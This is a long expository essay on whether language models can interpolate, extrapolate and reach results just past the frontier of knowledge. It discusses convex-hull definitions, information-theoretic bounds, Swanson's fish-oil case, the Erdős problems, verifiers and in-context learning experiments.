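# Can language models solve problems just past the frontier of human knowledge?

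## What do interpolation, extrapolation and the frontier of knowledge mean?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People wrote most of that text, which raises the question of whether a model can solve a problem that no person has solved, and how far past published work it can go. Sceptics often answer that models interpolate, or fill gaps between examples in their training text, but cannot extrapolate, or go beyond those examples. Researchers use both words in several senses, however, and a single answer from a model can be interpolation in one sense and extrapolation in another.

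### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Language models first learn to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This stage, called pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

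Models are then trained further. For mathematics and programming, the most important part of this training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model tries a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects the result (for example, by comparing it with a known answer or running the code against tests), and training makes the kind of attempt that passed more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. Many current models also produce a long stretch of intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which lets them break a hard problem into smaller steps.

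A verifier is any procedure that tells right answers from wrong ones. The strictest verifier in mathematics is a computer program that checks every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to ask.

After training, a model can draw on three sources of knowledge: its weights, its context and retrieval. The weights hold whatever it can recall without seeing a document. The context is all the text in front of the model as it works, including the question, any attached papers or worked examples, and its own working so far. Picking up a new fact or task from that text, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. In retrieval, a search engine or a stored collection supplies documents, and software places them in the context. A model with a search tool can therefore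 use a paper published last week, even though the paper is absent from its weights. Claims that a model "went beyond its training data" often overlook context and retrieval, because a result can lie well outside what the model learned in training and still be close to a document in its context.

### The geometric definition

Interpolation, in its oldest and simplest sense, means estimating a value between two known ones. If you know the temperature at noon and at two o'clock, you can interpolate the temperature at one. Guessing the temperature at midnight is extrapolation, because midnight falls outside the range you know.

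Most data have more than one number per case, and the usual way to extend the idea to them is the convex hull. If each training case is a point in space, the hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. A new point lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.

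Suppose a program predicts how tall a plant will grow from the amounts of two fertilisers, and it was trained on three plants: one that got no fertiliser, one that got 4 grams of the first kind and one that got 4 grams of the second. The training points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) form a triangle. A plant with 1 gram of each fertiliser falls inside the triangle, because (1, 1) = ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4). A plant with 3 grams of each falls outside. Each amount is within the range of the training data, but no training plant got a similar combination.

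With two dimensions this works well. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed how badly it works with many. They start from a theorem that the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi published in 1988. Draw N training points at random from the inside of a ball in d dimensions, then draw one more. As d grows, the chance that the new point lies in the hull of the others shrinks towards zero unless

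N > 2^(d/2) / d.

The required number of points thus grows exponentially with the dimension. For d = 100, which is only a grey picture of ten by ten pixels, it is 2^50 / 100, or about 11 trillion points. For d = 200 it is about 6 × 10^27. (The theorem concerns the limit of very large d, so these figures give a sense of scale and no more.)

The reason is that high-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. The outermost 5% of the radius holds about a tenth of the area in a disc, but more than 99% of the volume in a 100-dimensional ball. Almost every new point is therefore near the edge, in a direction that no training point covers.

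Real data can require more points than the theorem suggests. Balestriero and colleagues studied a neural network trained to classify photographs, which represents each picture internally as 512 numbers. They kept a random subset of those numbers and measured the share of test pictures that fell within the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30, although the formula requires only about 1,100 points in 30 dimensions.

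Networks like this one nevertheless classify new photographs well. If almost every new input lies outside the hull, then almost every success and failure is extrapolation, and the label doesn't separate what a model can do from what it can't. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion and ask for better geometric definitions. Under this definition, classifying one more photograph of a cat counts as extrapolation, so the claim in their title is not evidence that machines can make discoveries. Their experiments used images, but there is little reason to expect the definition to be more useful for language models, which represent each token with a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

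One objection is that natural data may lie on a curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If training points lie around the rim of a disc and test points lie nearer the middle, every test point is in the hull. If the disc is then bent into a dome, the hull of the rim is still a flat disc and the test points sit above it, even though they relate to the training points in the same way as before. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such a surface inside small image classifiers by compressing the activity of their last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and most test images lay within the hull in that compressed space. But hull membership was still a poor guide to whether the network classified an image correctly, and closeness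 to training examples predicted this better.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks both accounts are "probably right": most predictions are extrapolation when measured by the convex hull, and close to interpolation when measured along the surface. The two camps therefore disagree about which space to measure in, and the hull cannot settle that. Even so, in November 2026, *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua) still used "outside the convex hull" as one of its conditions for a task that language models cannot do.

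### Distribution, rule and ideas

Statisticians tend to ask instead whether a new case comes from the same probability distribution as the training data. A case is in-distribution if the process that produced the training set could also have produced it, with about the same frequency. This test is clear when a researcher builds the training set, but it is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, since nobody can say with confidence what such a process would not produce. *OODBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle images and text, calls the boundary "ill-defined" for models trained on open-world data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then introducing some. Those mistakes are out-of-distribution for the small model, although they are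 common in the data used to train commercial chatbots.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation more loosely, as giving reasonable answers in contexts unseen during training. Nearly any long, newly written question is such a context, so a model meets this definition by giving a reasonable answer to one.

Another sense of extrapolation concerns the underlying rule. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet. The comet was far outside the range of the earlier data, with an orbital period more than twice as long as any Newton had known. But it obeyed the same law as the planets, so anyone who knew the law could safely extrapolate that far. On this view, the distance from old cases to new ones matters much less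 than whether the model has learned the rule that governs both.

For open problems, nearness in ideas matters most. It depends on how much of the solution already exists in the literature and how much someone would have to add. Unlike the other senses of nearness, it has no agreed unit.

A puzzle by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which Mitchell and colleagues analyse, shows how much these senses can differ. A network has to output whatever number it receives. It trains on even numbers from 0 to 30 and is tested on odd ones, such as 7.

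- As a quantity, 7 lies between 6 and 8, both of which were in training. Copying it is interpolation.
- As five binary digits, 7 is 00111. Every even number ends in 0, so the last digit was never 1 in training, and 7 lies outside the hull. Copying it is extrapolation.
- By distribution it is extrapolation again, because the training process gave odd numbers a probability of zero.
- By rule, nothing is new. "Copy the input" covers 7 exactly as it covers 6.

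Experiments with networks show these differences. Mitchell and colleagues found that a simple one-layer network, fed the binary digits, learned the even numbers almost perfectly but failed on the odd ones because it had learned nothing about the last digit. A network built to apply the same operation at every digit position copied the odd numbers almost without error, as did one that first turned the digits into a single quantity. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had objected to Marcus that no method really extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. The puzzle fits that description rather well, but someone, or some training process, still has to find the representation.

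For language models, the least bad starting point is the training distribution, meaning the range of texts and tasks in training and how often each appears. A model interpolates when it answers a case that lies between cases in that range, and extrapolates when it answers one outside it. A claim that a model does either is incomplete unless it specifies the range, whether of sizes, topics, methods or ideas.

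### Three kinds of generalisation

Experimenters need a more concrete definition than "outside the range" to test models, and several have borrowed from the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted style of thinking to find out what its rules allow. Transformational creativity means changing one of those rules, which makes possible ideas that could not have come up before. In Boden's example, chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, and August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring opened up a branch of chemistry.

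*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a mathematics test of three kinds of generalisation. For each kind, it pairs training problems with test problems that differ from them in a controlled way.

*Exploratory* generalisation applies a known method to a harder case of the same type. For example, the model trains on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and is then tested on a twelve-sided figure.

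*Compositional* generalisation combines skills that the model learned separately. It practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and separately finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (Factorising both gives the answer, x² + 1.)

*Transformative* generalisation requires the model to drop a familiar method for a different one. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's by working through the cases. In the test, it has n − 1 copies of each of three letters and must count the words of length n. Working through the cases becomes impractical as n grows. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter.

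The small models that Sun and colleagues trained improved most on the exploratory problems and hardly at all on the transformative ones. These terms match Boden's only roughly. For Boden, exploration can produce quite surprising things within a style, while the exploratory problems in OMEGA are bigger versions of old ones. Boden also concedes that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, since even the smallest change of rule permits something that was impossible before. Boden adds that most of what professional scientists do is exploration, which means that a model could do a lot of research without transforming anything.

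Boden also distinguishes between an idea that is new to whoever has it and one that is new in history. Controlled tests such as OMEGA measure the first kind of novelty, since the answer should be new to the model but the examiner already knows it. Only an open problem, one with no known solution in the literature, can test for the second kind.

### Just past the frontier

The frontier of knowledge is the edge of what people have worked out and published. A problem lies just past it if it is open and its solution needs only a few steps beyond published work. Knowing that a problem is open doesn't tell us how many steps its solution needs.

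The Erdős problems lie at different distances from the frontier of knowledge. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind more than a thousand questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core that could "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). From the start of 2024 to August 2025, the status of 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved. Some of these were already at or within the frontier, because they had been solved years before and nobody had connected the solution to the list.

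Others were open mainly because they had received little attention. The mathematician Terence Tao told The Atlantic in *The Edge of Mathematics*, an interview from February 2026, that the list has a few prominent problems and many very obscure ones. He said that AI had solved the ones it had managed on its own by then with standard techniques, which an expert with half a day to spare might have tried. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the open problems AI had settled were about as hard as a medium or easy question from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

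Those judgements were made after a solution was found. It is much harder to judge beforehand how far a problem lies from existing knowledge. A problem's importance doesn't measure that distance. The mathematicians who contribute to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems rate how notable a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough, but a breakthrough may turn out to be closer to existing knowledge than a moderately interesting result. The number of steps to a solution also depends on who counts them, because a step that is routine in one field can be unheard of in another.

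The record of failed attempts is probably the best evidence available of how far away a solution is, but it can still mislead. In the spring of 2026 Bloom published a personal top ten of Erdős problems, partly to show that not all of them were easy for AI to solve. The Decoder reports that the list included the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom chose it because it had resisted proof for decades, and noted that nobody had improved the best upper bound since 1984. A month later OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by constructing an infinite family of counterexamples. The decades of failed attempts at a proof had given little indication of how far away a disproof was.

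## Can a system trained on existing knowledge produce new knowledge at all?

When Bloom put the unit distance conjecture in a top ten of Erdős problems, its falsity already followed from mathematics people knew, but nobody had worked that out. Anyone who argues that a system trained on existing knowledge can never produce new knowledge has to account for cases like this one.

### The information argument

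Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times and writes down only the first 60 results. A model trained on that record can learn at most 60 of the results. A larger network or more training won't help with the other 40, because nothing in the record depends on them.

The general form of this is a theorem called the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be the part of the world we care about, D the data and Z the trained model. If the model comes from the data and nothing else, then

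I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

In the coin example, the right-hand side is 60 bits. The proof is short. The data and the model together hold a certain amount of information about X, and we can add it up starting from either of them:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information about X that the model adds for someone who already has the data, and it is zero. I(X; Z) therefore equals I(X; D) minus a term that can't be negative, so it can't exceed I(X; D). Random choices during training don't loosen this bound, because they carry no information about the coin.

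The same reasoning applies to a model that repeatedly trains on its own output. Each version can hold at most as much information about the world as the one before, and in practice it usually holds less. Li and colleagues saw something like this with a model that judged whether chatbot replies met a user's standards, which it had to guess. Each new version trained on the previous version's verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but each version accepted fewer of them than the last, until the judge rejected nearly all of them.

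The bound changes when the model receives an outside signal S, such as the result of an experiment. The model can then hold up to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D) bits about X, where the second term is the information about X that S adds to the data D. For example, telling the model whether its guess about toss 61 was right gives it one more bit.

The argument is therefore decisive for coin tosses, but it doesn't rule out discovery in general, because a lot of new knowledge isn't new information in this sense.

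### Consequences nobody has worked out

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97, and no other pair of primes has the same product. In the theory of information that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, a person who has the number therefore has no uncertainty about its factors, even before working them out. The uncertainty is also zero bits for a product of two 300-digit primes, yet no published method could find those factors on existing computers in a reasonable time. Someone who did find them would have learned something without receiving any new fact about the world.

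The mismatch arises because Shannon's theory ignores how long a calculation takes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, imagine an observer with a time limit instead. Among all the programs that run within that limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X. The total counts the length of the program, |P|, plus the average number of bits needed to spell out the data with the program's help:

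|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can find in it. The remaining bits look random to that observer. Under these definitions, a calculation can create information, because its result may contain structure that the observer didn't have time to extract from the input.

Finzi and colleagues tested this by training language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that all change at once by a fixed rule. The simplest kind has only 256 possible rules, so a single byte can specify one. The models had to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were random noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as training continued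 and learned a good deal of structure that is very hard to see in the rule itself.

The order of the data matters too. The product of two primes is easy to predict if a text gives the primes first, but the primes are very hard to predict if it gives the product first, although in Shannon's theory both texts contain the same information.

A better-known example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person. The rules of chess are short, while the trained network takes up megabytes. Li and colleagues would presumably treat the result of each game as an outside signal. But the rules already determine who has won, so the result adds no information to them in Shannon's sense, and AlphaZero's strength came from calculation.

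A given model may still be unable to reach a given consequence. As the example of the 300-digit primes shows, a consequence can be fully determined and still be out of reach. Finzi and colleagues also caution that structure learned from one set of data may be useless for a particular new task.

### An answer split between two literatures

Some consequences of existing knowledge take hardly any calculation to find. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn because nobody has put the right publications together.

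Swanson's classic example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers tighten in the cold and cut off blood flow. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. For instance, a fatty acid in fish oil can make blood less viscous, and researchers had found unusually viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. Each literature contained half of an argument for trying fish oil, but the articles' references did not reveal the connection.

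Doctors reported the first clinical trial two years after Swanson published the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) gives the full results. Thirty-two patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to about 47 by the sixth week. The benefit was clearest in primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease. Five of the eleven patients with this form who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. The trial was small and its statistics were borderline, so it is better evidence that the idea had been worth testing than that fish oil works.

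*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) lists seven cases of this kind. In one, Swanson used eleven indirect connections to suggest that magnesium deficiency plays a part in migraine, and more than twelve groups of medical researchers later reported supporting results. Another was a warning that indomethacin, a drug that seemed to protect against Alzheimer's disease, might worsen some patients' thinking.

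There are probably many more undrawn conclusions, because researchers cope with the growth of science by specialising, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of specialties. A thousand specialties form about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand form about 2 million. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, describes other forms that such knowledge can take: hidden refutations, weak tests that are convincing only together, correlations that nobody has noticed, and solutions to similar problems in other fields.

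A language model's training data can contain both halves of such an argument, but the model may not connect them. Swanson and Smalheiser's software did not make such connections by itself. It listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and an expert had to judge which of them mattered. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, found the fish oil connection again with computer searches, but they knew what they were looking for.

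### Outdoing the teachers

Language models trained to imitate chess players have played at a higher level than those players, which counters another argument in principle, that a model trained to imitate people can be no better than they are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of online games, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both played at a level of about 1,500.

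They did so only at low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, the model copies the whole mixture of players, mistakes included, so on average it plays as well as the average player. Near zero, it almost always makes its most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model would also find the best move 40% of the time, but near zero it would find it almost every time.

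The vote works only when players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the model will too. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to factual knowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of people and places and had simulated experts write about it. When 100 experts were each right about only a fifth of the facts but made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can also do better than every expert if each writes mostly about what they know.

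Both methods recover answers that at least one source already had. Abreu and colleagues also describe a simpler version of the fish oil case, in which no source has the answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company, and another might know where that person was born. Neither can say where the company's founder was born, but a model that has learned both facts in a form it can combine might be able to.

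### Sutton's argument and the need for a test

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the Turing Award, makes a different objection. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his three premises. First, a generative model learns to produce things that resemble its examples, so when its output is good, that is usually because the examples were good. Second, discovery requires producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). Third, a purely generative model produces variation but doesn't evaluate it, so any good new idea is lost among the bad ones.

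A little arithmetic shows how much depends on evaluation. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 1 in 10,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 30,000 attempts, it is about 95%.

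Generating 10,000 answers, of which about one is correct, is almost useless without a verifier. Picking one at random gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A majority vote doesn't help either, because the right answer turns up about once, while a tempting wrong one may turn up hundreds of times. A verifier that accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones would still let through about 100 wrong answers for each right one. To be useful here, a verifier has to accept far fewer than one in 10,000 wrong answers. A computer that checks formal proofs can meet that standard, but a person skimming 10,000 proofs would accept too many wrong ones.

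Swanson's case would have had the same difficulty. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automatic method for ranking possible links between topics in the medical literature. The method ranked fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's by one measure and 1,512th by another. A laboratory that tested every candidate in the order given by the first measure would have run 1,024 other trials before reaching fish oil.

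A verifier is no use, however, if p is too small. Checking the factors of a 600-digit number takes one multiplication, but a random guess at a 300-digit prime has less than one chance in 10^290 of being right. Training matters because it can raise p from negligible to small. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If a model makes the same false assumption every time, ten thousand attempts are little better than one. Li and colleagues similarly argue that sampling is useless without both a signal and variety among the samples.

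Sutton's conclusion follows if all the premises hold, but the last one is true of few systems that people now use on hard problems. Sutton agrees that some AI systems are already capable of "true creativity and true discovery". He cites AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, and the programming tool Claude Code, whose programs either run correctly or fail. The Decoder notes that the criticism applies to models that don't evaluate their own output while they work. A model that writes out a chain of thought can do some of that evaluation, for instance by multiplying 83 by 97 to check that the product is 8,051.

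The requirement that a system retain what it learns is harder to dismiss. A model that finds a proof today doesn't learn from it, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Sutton wants systems that keep learning, and says that current networks tend to lose old knowledge or the ability to learn more. This limitation slows discovery but doesn't prevent it, because people can save the proof and give it to the next model.

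### Facts that someone has to measure

Kimuya and colleagues make a broader claim than Sutton. Under their definition, a task lies beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that the answer falls outside the convex hull of the training data, which is also true of most new photographs of cats. The second is that the task needs information from after training ended, which limits a model relying on its weights alone but not one that can search. The third is that the task needs causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't contain.

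They base this on the premises that a model writes one token at a time and cannot plan or backtrack within a single pass through its network, that its weights encode correlations between words but no model of the physical world, and that training favours plausible text over true text. They conclude that everything a model writes recombines or interpolates patterns from its training data.

The premise about backtracking is much weaker than it sounds, because a model with a long chain of thought makes thousands of passes and can write that a step has failed, then try another. Even if such reasoning only repeats patterns from the training data, as Kimuya and colleagues hold, it could still produce new results. Long division is a learned pattern, and anyone who follows it can divide two numbers that nobody has divided before. The fish oil hypothesis was also a recombination of existing knowledge.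 The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is further evidence against the argument's conclusion.

Their experiment tests something narrower. They asked a language model to write scripts to generate readings from a short circuit with diodes in it, and compared the output with measurements from a real circuit. In the real data, voltage and current departed from the governing law by about 0.006 ohms because each measurement had its own noise. In the generated data, the discrepancy was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, roughly the size of a computer's rounding error, which suggests that the script had calculated one quantity from the others. Giving the model the full experimental procedure didn't fix this. All the readings it then produced were below 0.3 volts, the level at which the diodes should start to limit the voltage.

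Part of that failure is poor simulation. A better script would get the voltage range right and add realistic noise, but the noise would still be made up. As with the last 40 coin tosses, nothing in the training data determines the readings of a particular circuit on a particular day, so the model has to guess them or someone has to measure them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction between more computation, which can reveal consequences already implicit in fixed data, and observation and intervention, which can supply new empirical input.

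The arguments therefore establish a limit on new facts about the world that the data don't imply, but not on unseen consequences of the data, although some of those take far too much computation to reach. Scientific questions often involve both. Swanson could connect fish oil to Raynaud's disease by reading, but it took a trial to find that the oil did not help patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

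## Can a model learn something new from its context?

Once doctors had published the fish oil trial, anyone could paste its results into a prompt. What a model can do with such new material depends on what in-context learning is, and researchers disagree about that.

A model that completes the prompt "bread → pain, milk → lait, egg →" with "œuf" already knew French, and the two examples only indicated which of its skills to use. Some researchers think all in-context learning is this kind of selection among existing skills. Others think a model can also work out a task it never met in training from the examples alone. According to de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, but models rely on prior knowledge as well as the examples, so it takes experiments to show how far the ability goes.

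Nobody can list every task in a web-sized training set, so researchers turned to small networks they could train from scratch on numbers alone.

### Guessing a hidden rule

The clearest of these experiments is by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, on sequences of pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers. A hidden rule w, also a list of eight numbers, turns it into y:

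y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise.

A sequence has up to 16 pairs, all made with the same w. At each step the network has to predict the next y from the pairs before it, without seeing w. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of rules in the training set, M, up to about a million. They then tested the network on rules that were not in the training set.

There are two ideal predictors to compare it with. One, which we can call the memoriser, knows the M training rules and nothing else. It estimates the hidden rule as a weighted average of them:

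ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²).

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training rule, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the sum over j is the rule's squared error on the pairs so far. The formula describes task selection, in which a rule that fits badly quickly loses its weight.

The other predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

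The rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the column of outputs and I is the identity matrix. The formula is ordinary line-fitting with a slight pull towards zero, which reduces the effect of noise when there are few pairs. It doesn't use the training rules, so it works for any w.

A case with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the training rules are y = x and y = 3x, the noise variance is 0.25 (as in the experiment) and the hidden rule is y = 5x. The first pair is (1, 5). The rule y = 3x misses by 2 and y = x misses by 4, so the memoriser puts practically all its weight on 3 and stays there however many pairs follow. Ridge regression estimates 5/(1 + 0.25) = 4 after the first pair and 4.7 after four such pairs, and it approaches 5 with more. The memoriser also fails when the hidden rule lies between its training rules. If the hidden rule is y = 2.2x, more pairs push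 its estimate towards 3, because 2.2 is closer to 3 than to 1.

Training ought to favour the memoriser, since no other predictor has a lower error on the training rules. With up to about 64 rules, the network matched the memoriser closely and did badly on new rules. With more rules, its predictions began to move towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues trained the network for longer on the same rules and found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Below it, the extra training made the network more like the memoriser, and above it, more like ridge regression, even though the memoriser has a lower error on the training rules. Just above the threshold, the network did as well as ridge regression on new rules, including those midway between two training rules.

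The threshold varied with the size of the network and the length of the rules. For a smaller network, it was only about 2,000 to 4,000 rules. It was higher for longer rules, at roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for rules of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. That rise is slow compared with the space of possible rules, which grows exponentially with their length. A network that relied on storing enough rules to have one near every possible case would presumably have needed far more.

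This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict can acquire a general method and use it on new cases. But every new rule was linear and came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training rules, so the network had learned to fit one family of rules.

### Rules from outside the training mixture

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer of 9.5 million parameters on mixtures of several families of rules, such as dense linear rules with 20 non-zero coefficients and sparse ones with only two. Given 16 pairs, it did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. So it could identify the family from the pairs. A network trained only on the sparse rules did badly on the dense ones, though both are linear.

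Next they trained a network on straight lines and sine waves and gave it points from a weighted average of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when the average was nearly all line or nearly all wave, but erratic when both contributed a lot. The network failed on these mixtures even though averaging two functions of the kinds in its training set counts as interpolation by the geometric definition.

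The network also failed on waves that were too fast or too slow. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 in a billion training sequences would have a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Performance held up on uncommon frequencies but broke down on those that were practically absent from training.

Those networks were tiny and weren't trained on text. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version that worked with tokens, as a language model does, but it barely learned. Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues got further in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?* (2025) with ByT5, a language model with 580 million parameters. Their hidden rule is z = ax + by, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. For example, a prompt might give the (x, y, z) triples (132, 5532, 5796) and (355, 22, 732), then ask for z when x = 4412 and y = 3356. The two triples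 imply that a = 2 and b = 1, so z = 12,180. They replaced every digit with an arbitrary symbol to keep the model from using arithmetic it had already learned.

They trained three versions of the model and tested all of them on rules with a = 5:

| Coefficients in training | Number of rules | Correct with 2 examples | Correct with 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b both include 5 | 100 | 93.6% | 97.9% |
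| b includes 5, but a does not | 90 | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| neither includes 5 | 81 | 0% | 6.6% |

In the middle row, the model had practised multiplying by 5 only in the second position, but with four examples it could usually do it in the first position too. This is compositional generalisation, which goes beyond picking a known task from a list. Without any practice at multiplying by 5, the model failed almost completely, although 5 lies between 4 and 6 and the examples contained everything needed to find the rule.

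The model in the bottom row was trained on 81 rules, which may be too few to show whether in-context learning can extrapolate. When Shinto and colleagues cut the 90 training rules of the middle row to 56, accuracy with four examples fell to 56.9%. It was 15.8% with 42 rules and 0.3% with 30. Raventós and colleagues needed thousands of rules before their networks generalised fully, though the two set-ups are too different for the numbers to carry over. Shinto and colleagues call for tests with more rules.

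They also checked whether the third model represented the new rules at all. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity identified which of the 100 rules a prompt used 99.3% of the time. They take this to mean that the model distinguishes an unseen task but can't use that distinction to produce an answer. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of all 100 rules, so the result shows only that the information was present in the model's internal activity.

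### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Commercial language models were trained on far more varied tasks than any of these networks, and people mostly give them documents rather than number pairs. A developer with new documents can put them in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods, mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It uses invented facts so that the model couldn't have already learned them.

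One set of facts describes made-up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave a description and four names to choose from. For the celebrities tested, the training data had always put the name before the description. After fine-tuning, the model scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it chose other names that it had been trained to write after a description. With the whole data set in its context, it answered nearly every question correctly.

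Syllogisms showed a similar gap. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. It scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning and much higher from context. Another test used an invented procedure called "derivatoids", which rewrites mathematical expressions according to arbitrary rules (an exponential bˣ becomes xᵇ, and "sin" becomes "meep"). With only a few examples, the model did better from context than from fine-tuning, and it handled new combinations of expressions about as well as those it had seen. But adding more examples to the context didn't help much, whereas fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

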